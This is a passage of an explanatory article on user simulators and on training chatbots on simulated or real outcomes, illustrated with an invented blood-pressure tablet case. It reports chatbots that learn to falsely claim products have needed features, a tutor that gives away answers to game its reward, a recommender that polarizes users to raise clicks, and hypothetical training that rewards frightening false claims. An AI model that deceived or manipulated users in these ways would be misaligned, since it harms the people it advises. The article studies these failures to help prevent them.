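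Ma and colleagues then ran 3,600 conversations between CogWM and six chatbots. In the donation task, without step-by-step reasoning prompts, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 79% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro 19%. A conversation counted as a success if another language model read the transcript and judged that the simulated user had decided to donate. The researchers leave it to future work to check whether CogWM's predicted states match what real users experience.

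### Giving an assistant access to the simulated state

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user state to produce training examples. The state includes the user's trust and unresolved goals, slow-changing facts such as values and constraints, and passing ones such as mood. At each turn, a language model updates the state and writes the user's message. An assistant called the Oracle, which has full access to the state, then replies. A student model learns to imitate these replies from the conversation alone.

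The Oracle knows when the simulated tablet user has secretly skipped a week, so it can respond to that without asking. Suppose two users send the same message, but only one has stopped taking her tablets. The Oracle gives each the right reply. The student sees identical messages with different replies, so it learns to give each reply some of the time, when it would do better to ask whether the user has stopped.

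Training on this data and on related question-answer examples raised one model's score for following users' preferences from 23.4% to 56.8%. All three models tested improved at personalization, but one model's scores for predicting the beliefs and actions of characters in stories fell by 8.2 and 7.0 points. These benchmarks test whether a model uses personal information and reasons about other minds, not whether the simulated states change as real people's do. Wang and colleagues describe the state as a set of control variables, not measurements.

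### Learning from shoppers' choices

Online shops record what people do, so a simulator can learn from actions as well as words. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to act as a user of a shop or recommender. In the paper's formulas, the state *s* is a text description of the current page, and the action *a* is something the user does, such as searching, clicking, buying or leaving.

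The model first learns to predict the next page from the current page and action, so the paper's "world model" describes the website rather than the shopper's mind. It then learns to choose as people do. For each human action in the data, the model proposes three alternatives and, given where each would lead, writes an explanation of why the person's choice was better. It is then trained on the explanation together with the choice. These explanations may be wrong about the person's reasons, because the prompt specifies which choice to defend.

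On recorded shopping sessions, AlignUSER predicted the exact next action 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the best earlier simulator. Its simulated sessions averaged 5.1 pages, compared with 5.3 for humans, and its purchase rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. Bougie and colleagues also compared simulated results with 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, and an extended version of AlignUSER had the highest correlation with the real number of pages visited.

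That is the strongest outside check on any of these four systems because it uses results from real experiments. But pages visited only measures engagement within a session, and the researchers say longer-term settings may need persistent memory and explicit long-term goals. None of the four papers compares its predictions with what people did after a conversation with a chatbot.

### How simulated users differ from people

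The largest direct comparison of real and simulated users is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same AI agent. The tasks came from a benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer.

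The simulators were easier to deal with than real people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once, and they changed approach quietly where a person might complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Four models built to imitate users produced success rates below the human figure, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

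Simulators also rate conversations more favorably than people do. On the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for the agent's human-likeness and 18% for its overall quality. The benchmark's automatic score wasn't a good substitute for human ratings either. Of the conversations scored as failures, people judged 70.6% successful.

Zhou and colleagues score each simulator out of 100 by averaging six measures: communication style, sharing of information, clarification, reactions to errors, accuracy about the agent's success rate, and agreement with human ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. This average can hide differences between a simulator's individual scores. Among the 16 simulators in the main results, GPT-4o was the most accurate about how often the agent would succeed, with an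 average error of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. But its communication style was among the least humanlike, so a developer who chose a simulator by how natural it sounded would have rejected it.

Rewriting one simulator's prompt to reflect what the researchers had learned about people didn't solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more humanlike, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its error about the agent's success rose from 18 to 29 points.

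In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made hard tasks look harder for an agent than they were with real people, and moderate tasks look easier. On tasks that the agent never completed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. On tasks that it completed about 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Developers therefore can't correct for easy simulated users by subtracting a constant from the agent's success rate.

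### Why SimulatorArena is more favorable

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *SimulatorArena*, where they describe simulators as a practical alternative to human evaluation. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models on math problems or documents, then rated the help they got. The best simulators' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.77 for math tutoring and 0.74 for writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for one with a human participant.

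The two studies agree that simulators without detailed profiles are too polite and wordy. In SimulatorArena, they averaged about 90 words per message in tutoring, compared with 16 for people. The favorable result comes from simulators with detailed user profiles, which GPT-4o extracted from the real conversations the simulators were meant to reproduce. A profile could include how the person wrote, how they gave feedback and which concepts they struggled with. A developer testing advice for new users wouldn't have this information.

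The studies also measure success differently. A rank correlation depends only on order. If three assistants succeed with 40%, 50% and 60% of people but with 60%, 70% and 80% of simulated users, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 even though every simulated figure is 20 points too high. Zhou and colleagues would count those 20 points as an error. Dou and colleagues also averaged the ratings into 27 groups, by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, which removes much of the noise from individual conversations. Their assistants ranged from small models to GPT-4o, so some were much better than others.

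A simulator that can distinguish a weak assistant from a strong one may therefore be useful for broad comparisons, but it may still be unable to rank two sensible answers about tablets. The ratings in both studies are immediate feedback, so even a simulator that matched them perfectly wouldn't show what users do later.

### Realistic responses can give the wrong effect

A developer choosing between answers needs to know how much the user's outcome would differ from one answer to another. A user simulator can predict typical behavior well and still get this difference wrong.

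Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models that predict people's responses well can also predict the effects of interventions. They used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on 11 interventions to influence climate attitudes and behavior. Three language models predicted each person's responses from a profile of that person. Their average error for individual responses was only 7% larger than that of two standard regression methods trained on human data. But their average error for the effects of the interventions was more than twice that of the regression methods, at about 9 percentage points compared with 4.

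Choosing a simulator for its accuracy on individual responses could worsen its estimates of effects. Showing the models examples from similar people gave the most accurate individual responses, but it increased the error in the estimated effect in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Across countries, the correlation between error in individual responses and error in the estimated effect was only 0.10.

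The largest errors were for behavior. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated responses it was 0.39, and 0.75 when the prompt had the model reason from beliefs to actions. A simulator with this fault would overestimate how much more likely users are to stay on treatment if they are convinced that stopping is risky.

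*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two field trials, in Ghana and Sweden, that had tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination. Both trials measured vaccination from official records, so the outcome didn't depend on what people said. In the Swedish data held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

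The researchers then trained the models on a pilot sample, a fifth of each trial. The predicted vaccination rates were then close to the real ones, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced the pilot's random errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment had appeared to raise vaccination by 1.6 percentage points, and models trained only on the pilot predicted increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Judged by their errors, the models showed no more skill in either country than a forecast that no intervention had any effect.

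In Sweden, these models did predict fairly well which people would get vaccinated, because the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccines. But a simulator that leaves out the intervention's effect can still look accurate, because an effect of 5 points changes the usual measure of individual prediction error by only about 0.002.

### Matching known rates

A developer should start by checking the simulator against how often real people follow advice. In the UK trial, about three quarters of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so a simulated user should not always follow it.

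The always-obedient simulator is easy to repair in this respect. Suppose each simulated tablet user follows the answer with probability *c*. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway, which means staying on treatment with probability *b*. To match the known results, the simulator needs

- careful answer: *c* + (1 − *c*)*b* = 0.74
- permissive answer: (1 − *c*)*b* = 0.41

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *c* = 0.33, and then *b* = 0.41 / 0.67 = 0.61. The simulator now reproduces both rates exactly, but it still fails on the blunt answer.

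| On treatment after three months | Permissive | Careful | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 41% | 74% | 55% |
| Simulated users who always obey | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulator fitted to the first two answers | 41% | 74% | 74% |

The fitted simulator cannot represent why one recommendation to continue works better than another. Two known rates were enough to set its two parameters, so matching those rates did not test whether its explanation was correct.

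### Predicting experiments it hasn't seen

The best test of a simulator is whether it predicts the effect measured in a randomized trial that was not used to build it. For example, the developer could compare the careful and blunt answers, since neither encourages anyone to stop. If 400 users received each answer and the measured gap matched the true gap of 19 points, the 95% interval would be about 12 to 26 points. The fitted simulator would fail this test because it predicts no gap. A simulator that also modeled side effects and predicted a gap of 16 points would pass, since 16 falls within the interval.

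A trial with only 30 users per answer would give an interval of about −5 to 43 points, and both simulators would pass. The vaccination study had this problem even with thousands of participants, because most of the effects were small. The developer should therefore also check whether the simulator beats baselines such as predicting no effect, repeating the pilot's result or fitting a simple regression.

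The test trials should differ from the earlier ones about as much as the next answer will. It also helps if their results are unpublished. GPT-4o's prediction for the Swedish payment, 4.2 points, matched the published estimate, but Batistoni and colleagues can't rule out that the estimate was in its training data.

### Checking subgroups

An accurate average can hide opposite errors. Suppose half the tablet users have severe side effects and half have mild ones:

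| Side effects | On treatment, careful | On treatment, blunt | Real gap (points) | Simulated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 70% | 37% | 33 | 19 |
| Mild | 78% | 73% | 5 | 19 |
| All users | 74% | 55% | 19 | 19 |

The simulator's predictions are exactly right overall but wrong for both groups, so they can't help a developer decide who needs the longer answer.

Such errors are likely, because simulated people tend to be too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared psychiatric patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. Larger models and different prompts did not remove the gap. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulators for AI agents, describes evidence that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups better than others. The developer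 should choose the groups before seeing the results and have enough real users in each to measure an effect.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Running more simulated users gives a more precise estimate of what the simulator predicts, but it doesn't show whether people will behave that way. With 100,000 simulated users per answer, the interval around the gap would be less than half a point either way, even for the simulator whose users always follow the advice.

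The simulator's past errors give a more realistic interval. Suppose its predicted effects on eight earlier trials were typically wrong by 4 points. If it now predicts that a new wording will keep 3 points more users on treatment, a reasonable 95% interval runs from about −6 to 12. This interval may be somewhat too wide because some of the past errors come from noise in the trials, but it could also be too narrow if the new wording is unlike anything tested before. The prediction is too uncertain to show whether the new wording is better, although the simulator might still be useful for ruling out a wording that it predicts will do 20 points worse.

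When several simulators give the same result, it is less likely to come from one model's quirks, but they may all simulate users who are too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many versions in simulation, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to evaluate it. Simulators are also used to train assistants, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with people.

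A developer who is running a trial anyway can use simulated outcomes without assuming they are accurate. Batistoni and colleagues tested a method that predicts the effect in a large group, then corrects it using the prediction errors in a smaller group whose real outcomes are known, much as the doubly robust estimator does. The method gives less weight to predictions that prove uninformative. In Sweden, the best model improved precision as much as adding about 250 people (15%) to the smaller group. A logistic regression on four questions about vaccines came within 3 percentage points of that gain.

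## Training on simulated consequences

A developer can also use a user model to train the chatbot. Simulated users act on each answer, the simulation predicts what happens to them, and training reinforces the answers that lead to good outcomes. The developer doesn't have to wait three months for a result or give real users the permissive answer. Liang and colleagues call their version Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

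### The training loop

RLHS has five steps:

1. The assistant talks with a simulated user.
2. The simulated user decides what to do.
3. A world model generates the outcome of that decision.
4. An evaluator who has seen the conversation and the outcome compares them with a second conversation and its outcome, and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to reply as it did in the preferred conversation.

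Ordinary RLHF doesn't simulate the consequences of advice, so the evaluator has to guess them. In the tablet case, RLHS might show the evaluator that one simulated user stopped treatment and had dangerously high blood pressure three months later, while another saw her prescriber and switched drugs.

The last step can use either of two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a reward model on the comparisons, then adjusts the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

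How much the evaluator sees of the outcome can vary. With *partial hindsight*, a shopper learns only whether the product she bought has the feature she needed, while *oracle hindsight* gives her the full information.

### Why false hopes earn no reward

After the conversation, let *z* be the user's state of mind and *s* the relevant facts about the world, such as whether her blood pressure would stay safe without tablets. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is the utility that a user with that state of mind can expect if those are the facts. Liang and colleagues define two ways to average it:

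- *foresight value* = E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from the user's own beliefs
- *hindsight value* = E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from the world model

The user's state of mind affects both values because it determines what she does. But only the foresight value also depends on what she believes will happen.

Suppose she has a 10% chance of being fine without treatment, according to the world model. The permissive answer leads her to believe the chance is 90%, and the careful answer leads her to believe it is 20%. Stopping treatment is worth 1 if she would be fine and −1 if not, and staying on some suitable treatment is worth 0.5 either way. As before, 59% of users stop after the permissive answer and 26% after the careful one.

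| | Permissive | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Hindsight value | −0.27 | 0.16 |

If the permissive answer made her completely certain without changing what she does, its foresight value would rise to about 0.80, but its hindsight value would stay at −0.27. If that certainty also led ten more users in every hundred to stop, the hindsight value would fall to −0.40. Training on hindsight therefore gives the assistant no reward for raising false hopes and penalizes it when those hopes lead to bad decisions.

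This can work even if the world model is inaccurate. If its estimate of her chance of being fine were 30% instead of 10%, the careful answer would still score higher, 0.27 to −0.03. The incentive depends on the assistant's words being unable to change that estimate. But a large enough error would still train the wrong behavior. If the estimate were above 75%, stopping would look better than continuing, and the permissive answer would score higher without any deception.

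### Results in shopping, restaurants and courses

The experiments used restaurant advice, course advice and the simulated shop in which training on immediate judgments had made the chatbot deceptive. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. The customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Meta with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the evaluator and served as the world model. Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

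In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third, at $1,010, has no resolution listed. On the usefulness scale described earlier (here called true utility), the $1,438 set scores 1 and the $1,860 set scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

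With PPO, Llama-2-7B reached an average utility of −0.71 after training on immediate feedback and 0.18 after training with partial hindsight, slightly above the score of 0 for buying nothing. Simulated customers gave the hindsight-trained assistant a lower average rating, about 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.9, although it was more truthful. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model, utility was still 0.12. Hindsight training also raised true utility in the restaurant and course settings.

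Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, assigning 100 to each. Participants had to buy a product with a required feature. They could ask the chatbot about features and prices, and they rated the service. After learning whether the product had the feature, buyers rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
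|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference in immediate ratings is well within what chance could produce, so a developer who compared the two versions on ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. The other differences are large and statistically clear. However, participants didn't spend their own money, the chatbot's answers were written in advance, and the study took about five minutes. The outcome was only a statement about a product feature, which is much easier to judge than three months without tablets.

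In a separate check, the simulated evaluator agreed with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but an evaluator with a true agreement rate of 90% would also match the majority in all ten about a third of the time.

The experiments used two small, old models, Llama-2-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and people now take advice from far more capable systems. A stronger model might deceive more subtly, or might find ways to please an evaluator that a small model would miss. No independent team appears to have replicated the experiments, although several projects from 2025 and 2026 train on simulated consequences in other ways.

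### Outcomes without a table of facts

The shop's simulation could draw on a table of each product's true features, but no such table exists for what happens when someone stops taking a tablet. The developer has to generate the outcome another way, and the obvious choice is a language model that reads the conversation and continues the story. The argument then fails, because the assistant's reassurance is part of that model's input. The model is more likely to write a good outcome when the story begins with an expert saying a pause is safe.

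To keep the assistant's claims from influencing the world model, Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of its prompt. In the tablets example, the developer could write a medical record for each simulated user in advance, then give the world model only that record and what the user did. This doesn't correct mistakes that both models share. If the assistant says the user can stop taking the tablets because its training data understates the risk of stopping, a world model built from the same data will probably understate it too. The developer would do better to take the risks from clinical studies and use a language model only to describe the result.

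The missing table also matters because immediate feedback does the most harm when facts are unknown. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often Llama-3-8B said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Before training on satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
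| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Estimates of the model's internal probabilities suggest that it could still distinguish these cases after training, but that its statements depended less on which case applied. A chatbot seldom has enough information to determine whether a particular user would be safe without her tablets, so her question resembles the case in the middle row.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate the consequences of advice. The model lists events that could follow from the advice, then events that could follow from those, and labels each with its likelihood, timing and severity. It also describes how the affected groups would fare. The assistant uses this information to rewrite its answer, and DPO then trains it to favor the rewritten answers. On safety benchmarks, GPT-4o as judge usually chose the resulting answers over those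 from other methods.

Nobody compared the projected events with what happens to people who follow the advice. Of the errors the researchers classified in the projections, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies, meaning that one event didn't plausibly lead to the next. This is the worst kind of error for this purpose. In their one historical test, the simulation predicted legal trouble for a carmaker that cheats on emissions tests. They had removed names and dates from the prompt, but a model trained on text about the Volkswagen scandal could easily recognize it.

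In chess, an engine can replace the table because it can score any move without access to what a tutor said about it. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a chess tutor by rewarding it when a simulated student's next move improved, as scored by the engine Stockfish. The simulated student was either GPT-5.4 or a model trained on real players' games. Competitive players judged the tutor's explanations free of misleading errors 90.5% of the time when it had trained with the student based on real games, 71.6% when it had trained with GPT-5.4, and 75.7% when it had no such training.

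The first two figures differ by only three of 74 judgments, so they don't show that training with GPT-5.4 did harm. The third tutor's lead is larger, but its reward also penalized misdescribing the board, while the GPT-5.4 version's reward did not. That penalty probably accounts for some of the gain in accuracy. An independent engine can check whether the student's move improved, but a tutor can still prompt a good move with a false explanation.

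### What the evaluator sees

In practice, the evaluator reads the conversation as well as the outcome, so a warm or confident answer can sway the judgment, even though in the theory the conversation affects the hindsight value only through what the user does.

Suppose an evaluator's score for the tablet answers is a weighted average of two parts. The first is the original rating, 4.6 for the permissive answer and 4.0 for the careful one. The second is an outcome score that runs from 1 if every user has stopped to 5 if none has, and here the permissive answer gets 2.6 and the careful one 4.0. The careful answer wins only if the outcome score gets more than about 31% of the weight.

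Shoppers in the human study lowered their ratings of the deceptive chatbot by more than a point once they learned the truth, so they evidently gave the outcome considerable weight. But the outcome there was a missing feature, which is unambiguous and easy to blame on the chatbot. An evaluator might dismiss a raised blood pressure reading in a simulated user who feels well. The developer could reduce this problem by having the outcome scored separately, without showing the evaluator the conversation, and using a second score for qualities such as clarity and courtesy.

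### Late, rare and hidden harms

A simulation that stops after a week would show a user who feels better without her tablets. Feedback given in hindsight would favor the permissive answer even more strongly than her first reaction did.

Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping too early. If the reward at each step lies between a lowest and a highest value, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

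γ^(*N*+1) · (highest − lowest) / (1 − γ)

where *N* is the number of steps that the evaluator sees and γ is the discount. Let a month on treatment be worth 1 and a month off it 0, with a discount of 0.9 a month, so that the most a user can ever accumulate is 10. The possible error is 6.6 after three months, 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. The limit shrinks quickly enough to be useful, but it guarantees very little at three months. It also assumes that the outcomes themselves are right.

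Rare harms are hard to learn from simulated endings, even over a long horizon. In the invented case, the permissive answer causes about 1.5 additional strokes or heart attacks per 1,000 users in the first year. If the training data contained 10,000 permissive conversations, as many as there were comparisons in the shop, about 15 would end in a stroke or heart attack caused by the answer. More than 100 others would end in one regardless of the answer. An evaluator who sees one simulated ending at a time would therefore rarely see a harm that the answer caused. The developer could instead show the evaluator the change in yearly risk, from 1% to 1.5%, alongside every answer that leads a user to stop.

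Partial hindsight can also hide what the user missed. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and found that it had adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal the mistake. A chatbot that advises patients about their tablets could similarly fail to mention that other drugs exist. The patient would stay on treatment and put up with swollen ankles, and the evaluator would see a success. A simulation can correct for this by giving the same simulated user two answers, one that mentions the alternative and one that doesn't, and showing the evaluator both results. Real follow-up can't do this.

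Tutoring shows the problem with measuring an outcome too soon. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a math tutor on whether a simulated student could solve the problem right after the conversation. With that reward alone, the share of problems solved rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. Adding a penalty for conversations that other models judged to be poor teaching cut this to 10.6%, but also reduced the gain in problems solved to 25.3 points. Asking the student to solve a different problem a week later would have been a better measure of what the student had learned. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses an even earlier outcome, the predicted correctness of the student's next reply, and calls for work with real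 students.

### Rewards from simulated future turns

A less ambitious approach simulates only the rest of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply by what it leads to over the next few turns:

reward of a reply = E[*R*(conversation so far + reply + future turns)]

The score *R* is the sum of success at the user's task and a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. A simulator continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply to estimate the average *R*. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

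Training on simulated consequences changes which replies earn a reward. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but guesses wrong about some of what she wants. Another asks which method she prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness favors the first reply, but when the simulation includes later turns, the question earns the higher reward because it leads to correct code.

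Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document writing, coding and math, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. On the math problems, the trained model, CollabLLM, reached a final accuracy of 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The training can also make the assistant ask too many questions. On another dataset, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

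For the tablet user, this reward would encourage the chatbot to ask which drug she takes and what side effects she has. But the reward only covers the conversation. If she closes with "Great, I'll stop tonight", the conversation may still count as quick, engaging and successful. To account for what happens afterwards, the developer would have to simulate her later decisions and their outcomes, which would raise the same problems as RLHS.

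The choice of simulator also affects whether the gains carry over to people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model as the user earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. They preferred the one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58% of the time. CollabLLM did improve with a role-playing simulator, perhaps because each of its simulated users had a definite task, such as recreating a particular article.

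*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives the user simulator a hidden state that includes its own rating of the conversation. These simulators were more useful for training assistants than ones fine-tuned without this hidden information. Simulators whose hidden state held only ratings gave the best feedback but behaved least like real users. However, the ratings are still immediate feedback.

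### Learning from logged conversations

A developer with logs and outcomes can train on them without a simulator. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, choose the policy π that maximizes

Σ *r*ᵢ log π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

where *r* is the reward of a logged conversation, *a* is the reply and *h* is what came before it. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate every example equally. Here it imitates each one in proportion to its reward.

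The method avoids importance weights, which become very large for long texts. Its derivation replaces each weight *w* in the importance-weighted value of a policy with 1 + log *w*, which is never larger than *w*. Maximizing the new expression therefore raises a lower bound on the policy's value. Because *w* and 1 + log *w* are equal only when *w* is 1, the bound is exact only for the old policy.

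In the log of 1,000 tablet conversations, 328 successes followed the permissive answer and 148 followed the careful one. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the best policy by this formula gives the careful answer 148/476 = 31% of the time, up from 20%. This would raise the share of users on treatment from 47.6% to 51.3%. Giving the careful answer 90% of the time would raise it to 70.7%, but the lower limit on that policy's value is only 2%.

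Training again on fresh logs would continue the improvement. Each round multiplies the odds of the careful answer by 74/41, or about 1.8, so its probability would reach 90% after six rounds. Each round requires a three-month wait for outcomes, so all six would take a year and a half.

Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a version that subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Failures get negative weights, so training pushes the model away from permissive answers instead of having it imitate the ones that happened to end well. The model changes faster, but the lower limit no longer holds. In the tablet example, training would keep making the permissive answer less likely until it disappeared, whether the difference in the log was real or due to chance.

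Both versions can learn only from replies in the log, and they inherit any hidden confounding in the log. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on simulated conversations, using conversation quality as the reward. They did not test it on logs that include later outcomes.

### Training on real outcomes

Companies already train models on real outcomes when those outcomes arrive quickly. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model that Meta trained on the past performance of advertisements. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, its text raised click-through rates by 6.7% compared with text from a model that imitated selected ads. This worked at such a scale because clicks are plentiful and take seconds to collect.

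*SalesLoop* (2026) reports on a system that ranks potential customers for salespeople and learns from a slow outcome, actual sales of expensive goods. Over 160 days, it raised sales by 4.7% in one market (p = 0.047) and 8.7% in another (p = 0.002). The system chooses whom to contact but not what to say, so it has much less to learn than an advice chatbot.

Developers can try to speed this up with an early reward, but that reward may favor the wrong options. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a deployment where this happened, judged by conversions over 30 days. A later deployment brought no business gain. The paper's explanation is that the available options had nearly the same effect on most of the customers who converted, so no choice of reward could have helped.

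The tablet developer could have the same problem, since the answers that are safe to try on real users may differ by only a few points. Each user also gives just one yes or no after three months, which is very little information about which of an answer's roughly 200 words affected the outcome.

### Comparing the training signals

| Training signal | Data needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
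| Immediate ratings | Users' ratings or comparisons | Low | Rewards false hopes and flattery |
| Hindsight simulation | Simulated users, and outcomes that don't depend on the assistant's claims | Days of computing for a small model | Shares the assistant's mistakes; misses late, rare or hidden harms |
| Simulated future turns | A realistic user simulator and a task with a result to check | Several simulated continuations for every candidate reply | Counts success when the conversation ends |
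| Reward-weighted logs | Logged conversations with later outcomes | Cheap training, expensive follow-up | Stays close to the old chatbot; repeats confounding |
| Real delayed outcomes | Thousands of users followed for each version | Months for each round | Too little information to shape the wording; can't try dangerous answers |

RLHS required little computing. Generating the comparisons took over two days and fine-tuning took another one or two, on at most a few graphics processors. By contrast, each real conversation in the CollabLLM study cost $10 in participant payments, not counting any follow-up.

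For the tablet chatbot, the choice of training signal should depend on how much two answers differ in their effects. The permissive and careful answers are 33 points apart, so even a simulator whose predicted effects are typically wrong by 4 points would rank them correctly. Hindsight simulation is well suited to removing answers like the permissive one, provided that the risks come from clinical data. It can't show whether offering to draft a message to the prescriber raises the share of users who stay on treatment by 3 points. The developer needs a trial with real outcomes to measure that, and the same trial can check whether the simulation-trained chatbot keeps more users on treatment than the version it replaces.

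## When the objective rewards changing or pressuring the user

A chatbot trained on later outcomes is rewarded for what the user does, so training can reinforce any answer that moves her toward the rewarded action, including one that frightens her. Suppose that during training the chatbot produces a new answer to the tablet question, falsely telling her that most people who stop have a stroke within a few years. In the invented figures, a year without treatment raises her risk of a stroke or heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. But the alarming answer keeps 85% of users on treatment after three months, compared with 74% for the careful answer. A developer who rewards only treatment at three months will therefore train the chatbot to give the alarming answer.

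Hindsight simulation doesn't prevent this, because it removes the reward for false hopes but not for false fears that lead to good decisions. With the values used earlier (0.5 for staying on treatment and an average of −0.8 for stopping), the alarming answer has a hindsight value of about 0.3, compared with 0.16 for the careful one.

The health gain is small. If the 11-point lead lasted a year, it would prevent about one stroke or heart attack for every 1,800 users who got the alarming answer. All 1,800 would have read a false claim, and some would stay on an unsuitable drug because they were afraid to change anything. The developer could penalize worry and side effects in the reward, but would have to anticipate every kind of pressure. A chatbot that predicts its users well could find the kind that works on each user, perhaps fear for one and guilt about her children for another.

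### A recommender that polarized its users

Much of the early work on this problem concerned recommender systems. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing people's opinions to increase engagement. In the paper's simulation, a recommender chose 30 political articles for each user, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earned a reward for every click. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users favor their own side more.

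The recommender learned to exploit this. With a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn what she liked. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed her left-wing articles, which she now liked more than before. This strategy can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. If seeing the right-wing articles raised the 40% to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, she would click about two fewer articles in the second quarter but about five more of the 15 in the second half.

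A crude policy that didn't polarize users got about as much reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing policy. The experiment assumed that articles polarize users, so it doesn't measure how strongly real articles do this.

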